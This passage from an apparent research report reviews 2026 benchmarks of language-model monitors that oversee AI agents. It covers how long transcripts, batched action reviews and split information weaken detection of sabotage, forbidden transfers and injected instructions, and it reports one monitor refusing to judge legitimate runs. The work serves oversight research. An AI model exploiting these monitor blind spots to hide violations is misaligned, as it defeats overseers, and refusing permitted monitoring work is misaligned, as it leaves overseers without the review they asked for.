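In *TeamGym* (October 2026), Park, Jeong and colleagues ran another test with more realistic material, drawing problems from 12 collections of contracts, company filings, medical documents, program code and similar sources. For each problem, they identified a minimal set of facts that together settle the answer, and checked that GPT-5.5 could solve the problem at least once when it had the whole set. Across eight models, the average success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were split among the members of a team than when one model had them all. It fell by a further 19.9 points when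 the members were given the source documents instead and had to find the facts themselves.

Monitors have a harder task because they start with logs rather than a list of decisive facts. The second loss should be expected when a file monitor has to pick the one relevant consent form out of 10,000 without knowing which client the agent emailed.

Park and colleagues also found no single best way to organise the discussion. On legal problems where the whole team had one decisive fact in common, letting each speaker choose the next beat having everyone respond at once by 3.9 points. When the team included a member with no decisive fact, letting speakers choose did 9.8 points worse than having everyone respond at once. Training the models on the quality of the team's final decision improved results and changed how the members shared information.

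### When the answer requires a computation

HiddenBench tasks become easy once all the facts are shared. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that still require a computation afterwards. They divided data evenly among 2 to 100 agents, which had to find a joint answer such as the largest number, running totals or a sorted list. The 30 tasks fall into three levels according to how much communication an efficient solution needs. The researchers tested three open-weight models from 2025, each with six team sizes and three ways of communicating, for a total of 54 configurations. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time on average, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2%.

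Without instructions, the agents usually found a sensible way to communicate. To find the largest number, nearly all of them reported to one agent. To compute running totals, they mostly wrote to their neighbours, and to sort, almost every agent wrote to all the others. But they often got the answer wrong. In one run, 100 agents had to compute an XOR checksum, which applies the parity rule to each binary digit of their numbers. They gave 12 different answers, although an ordinary program could have computed the checksum exactly from one number per agent.

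Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents communicate well but reason badly about what they receive. Their classification of about 300 runs is less one-sided:

- In 37.2% of runs, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough others.
- In 29.9%, the agents' final answers differed.
- In 28.6%, agents had received all the data and still computed the wrong answer.

A run could have more than one of these problems. Submitting too early is partly a failure to gather information, so poor reasoning explains only some of the errors.

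The benchmark also includes a single agent that receives all the data. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's success rates. "Split" means that each agent had a share of the data, and the amount of data grew with team size.

| Data for | Simplest tasks, split | Simplest tasks, one agent | Hardest tasks, split | Hardest tasks, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 82.0% | 96.7% | 41.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 agents | 51.3% | 76.7% | 9.0% | 60.0% |
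| 50 agents | 18.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| 100 agents | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The single agent did better at every size, but it also failed at most tasks once the data grew large enough. So moving all the logs to one language model would remove the losses from communication but not the failures caused by volume. Where a rule depends on a count, a match or a parity, the company can use an ordinary program for the comparison and keep language models for the parts that require judgement.

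### Long transcripts

A monitor can perform worse when given more material, even if it still has everything it had before. Martin and Roger note in *Classifier Context Rot* that transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely included any above 100,000. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, all from the first half of 2026, as monitors on runs in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous. The monitors missed the dangerous action 2 to 30 times as often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when they read the original run alone.

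An ideal reasoner would lose nothing here, because it could ignore the harmless part. Real monitors can avoid some of the loss. More reasoning before the verdict usually helped, and so did checking the run at several points as it grew. Periodic reminders of what to look for helped them catch obvious violations but not the subtlest ones.

Long transcripts can also make monitors too suspicious of harmless runs. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, as monitors of an agent that makes bank transfers. The monitors rated how suspicious each run was from 1 to 5. On transcripts above 50,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave forbidden and allowed runs nearly the same average score. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge most of the runs with one kind of violation, apparently because it treated the monitoring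 task as a request to help with the crime.

### Reviewing more actions at once

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied monitors that approve an agent's planned actions before it carries them out. They varied how many actions the monitor reviewed in one go, from one to eight. Each test used a pair of plans that were identical except for the last action, which was correct in one and wrong in the other. The six monitors included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. These are their results for an agent that handles retail orders:

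| Actions reviewed at once | Opus 4.8: bad plans rejected | Opus 4.8: good plans rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol: bad plans rejected | GPT-5.6 Sol: good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 95.5% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 19.4% | 100% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 32.3% | 99.0% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 74.2% | 99.5% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A monitor that reviewed eight actions rejected every plan, so it could not tell good plans from bad ones. Longer reviews look safer if only the bad plans are counted. For all six monitors, the difference between the rejection rates for bad and good plans was largest when they reviewed one or two actions. This was true both in the retail setting and in a second setting where agents operate several apps. The retail setting had only 31 good plans, but the second had 200 and showed the same pattern less sharply.

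The monitor did worse here mainly because it lacked information, rather than because it had more to read. When a monitor reviews eight planned actions together, the agent has not yet carried out the first seven, so the monitor cannot see their results. It may have to approve a refund, for example, before the agent has looked up the order. Han and colleagues tested this explanation by giving Llama-3.3-70B the results that the earlier actions would have produced. With eight actions, the share of good retail plans that it rejected fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. Adding irrelevant text of a similar length had no such effect.

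The monitor still did best with two actions, so missing results may not explain the whole effect. In the setting with several apps, supplying the results removed only 38% of the increase in false rejections. But most of the retail effect is evidence for pooling, since the monitor improved when it received information it had lacked.

### Extracting first and judging afterwards

Some monitors detect more sabotage when they receive less information. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage* reports this in three test environments and calls it the less-is-more effect. It also proposes having one model pick out relevant excerpts from the agent's run and another score only those excerpts. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, this method raised the detection rate in one environment by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. In the other environments,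 it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

Yang and colleagues tried a similar method on their bank transfers. One model turned the transcript into a ledger of relevant facts, and a second model judged the ledger without seeing the transcript. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores of forbidden and allowed runs again differed by more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even above 50,000 tokens. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the violations that needed more complex reasoning.

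Both methods resemble Anthropic's summarisation system and, like it, depend on what the first model keeps. Yang and colleagues wrote separate extraction instructions for each of the four kinds of violation they tested, which gave the first model good guidance on what to keep. A company cannot write such instructions for harms it has not anticipated. For one kind of violation, the judge also sometimes missed the problem because the ledger described it in neutral wording.

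### The current message or the whole history

The experiments on length mostly added material irrelevant to the violation. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests the choice between a narrow and a wide view more directly, because it compares them on the same runs. It covers misuse spread over several requests and malicious instructions in tool results.

The benchmark also measures timing. For each harmful run, it defines a window from the agent's first harmful step to the moment the agent achieves the harmful goal. The monitor's first alarm counts as timely if it falls inside this window. The table gives results for monitors based on Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from 2026, with false alarms on at most 10% of harmless runs.

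| What the monitor judges | Spread over requests: detected | Spread over requests: timely | Malicious instruction: detected | Malicious instruction: timely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The agent's current action, with the whole history | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Excerpts from the history that a first step selects | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

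Adding the history reduced the share of missed runs from about a fifth to about a twentieth for misuse spread over requests, and to almost zero for malicious instructions. The monitor with only the current message also did well, even on misuse spread over requests. Unlike in the parity example, one message can provide evidence of misuse without proving it.

Extracting excerpts first made little difference to detection. It improved timing for misuse spread across requests but slightly worsened it for malicious instructions, so the less-is-more effect does not hold in every case.

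Even the best monitor raised a timely alarm in only half of the runs with misuse spread across requests. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. An early alarm may still prevent harm, but it interrupts the agent before a reviewer has much to judge. Another monitor, which saw the whole history but judged the combined intent of the requests, detected 95.6% of these runs but raised a timely alarm in only 16.6%. Performance therefore depended on what the monitor had to judge as well as what it could see.

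The timely figures are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds on the same runs they used for testing. Choosing them on separate runs lowered the figures for spread-out misuse by about 12 percentage points on average. Gemma 4 also wrote the agents' side of these runs, although the researchers repeated the main comparisons with eight other models.

### Choosing between a narrow view and a pooled one

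Whether pooling helps depends on how much a narrow view can reveal about whether a particular rule was broken. In the false-report case with four equally likely trajectories, a monitor with one log can only guess, so a language model that reads both logs still does clearly better even if it misjudges 30% of runs. Xu's test with two customers' data showed this kind of gain in practice.

A narrow monitor can do better than a wide one at enforcing a rule that it can check alone. Suppose a monitor that reads only commands catches 98% of forbidden database deletions, while a model that reads the agent's complete transcript catches 80% because the transcript is so long. Replacing the narrow monitor with the wide one would then make oversight worse, even though the wide one has strictly more information.

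A company can keep narrow monitors for acts visible in one log and pool only the information needed for rules that relate one log to another. To detect a false report, the company can match each claim in the report with the relevant log entry. A program can do this if both are structured records, and otherwise a language model can judge one short pair at a time. This avoids the long transcripts on which monitors miss violations and the open discussions in which models fail to mention the decisive fact.

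Such targeted comparisons work only for relationships that someone thought to check. Finding an unexpected connection between two logs requires a reader with a broad view of both, and the experiments on long transcripts show that current language models are least reliable at this task.
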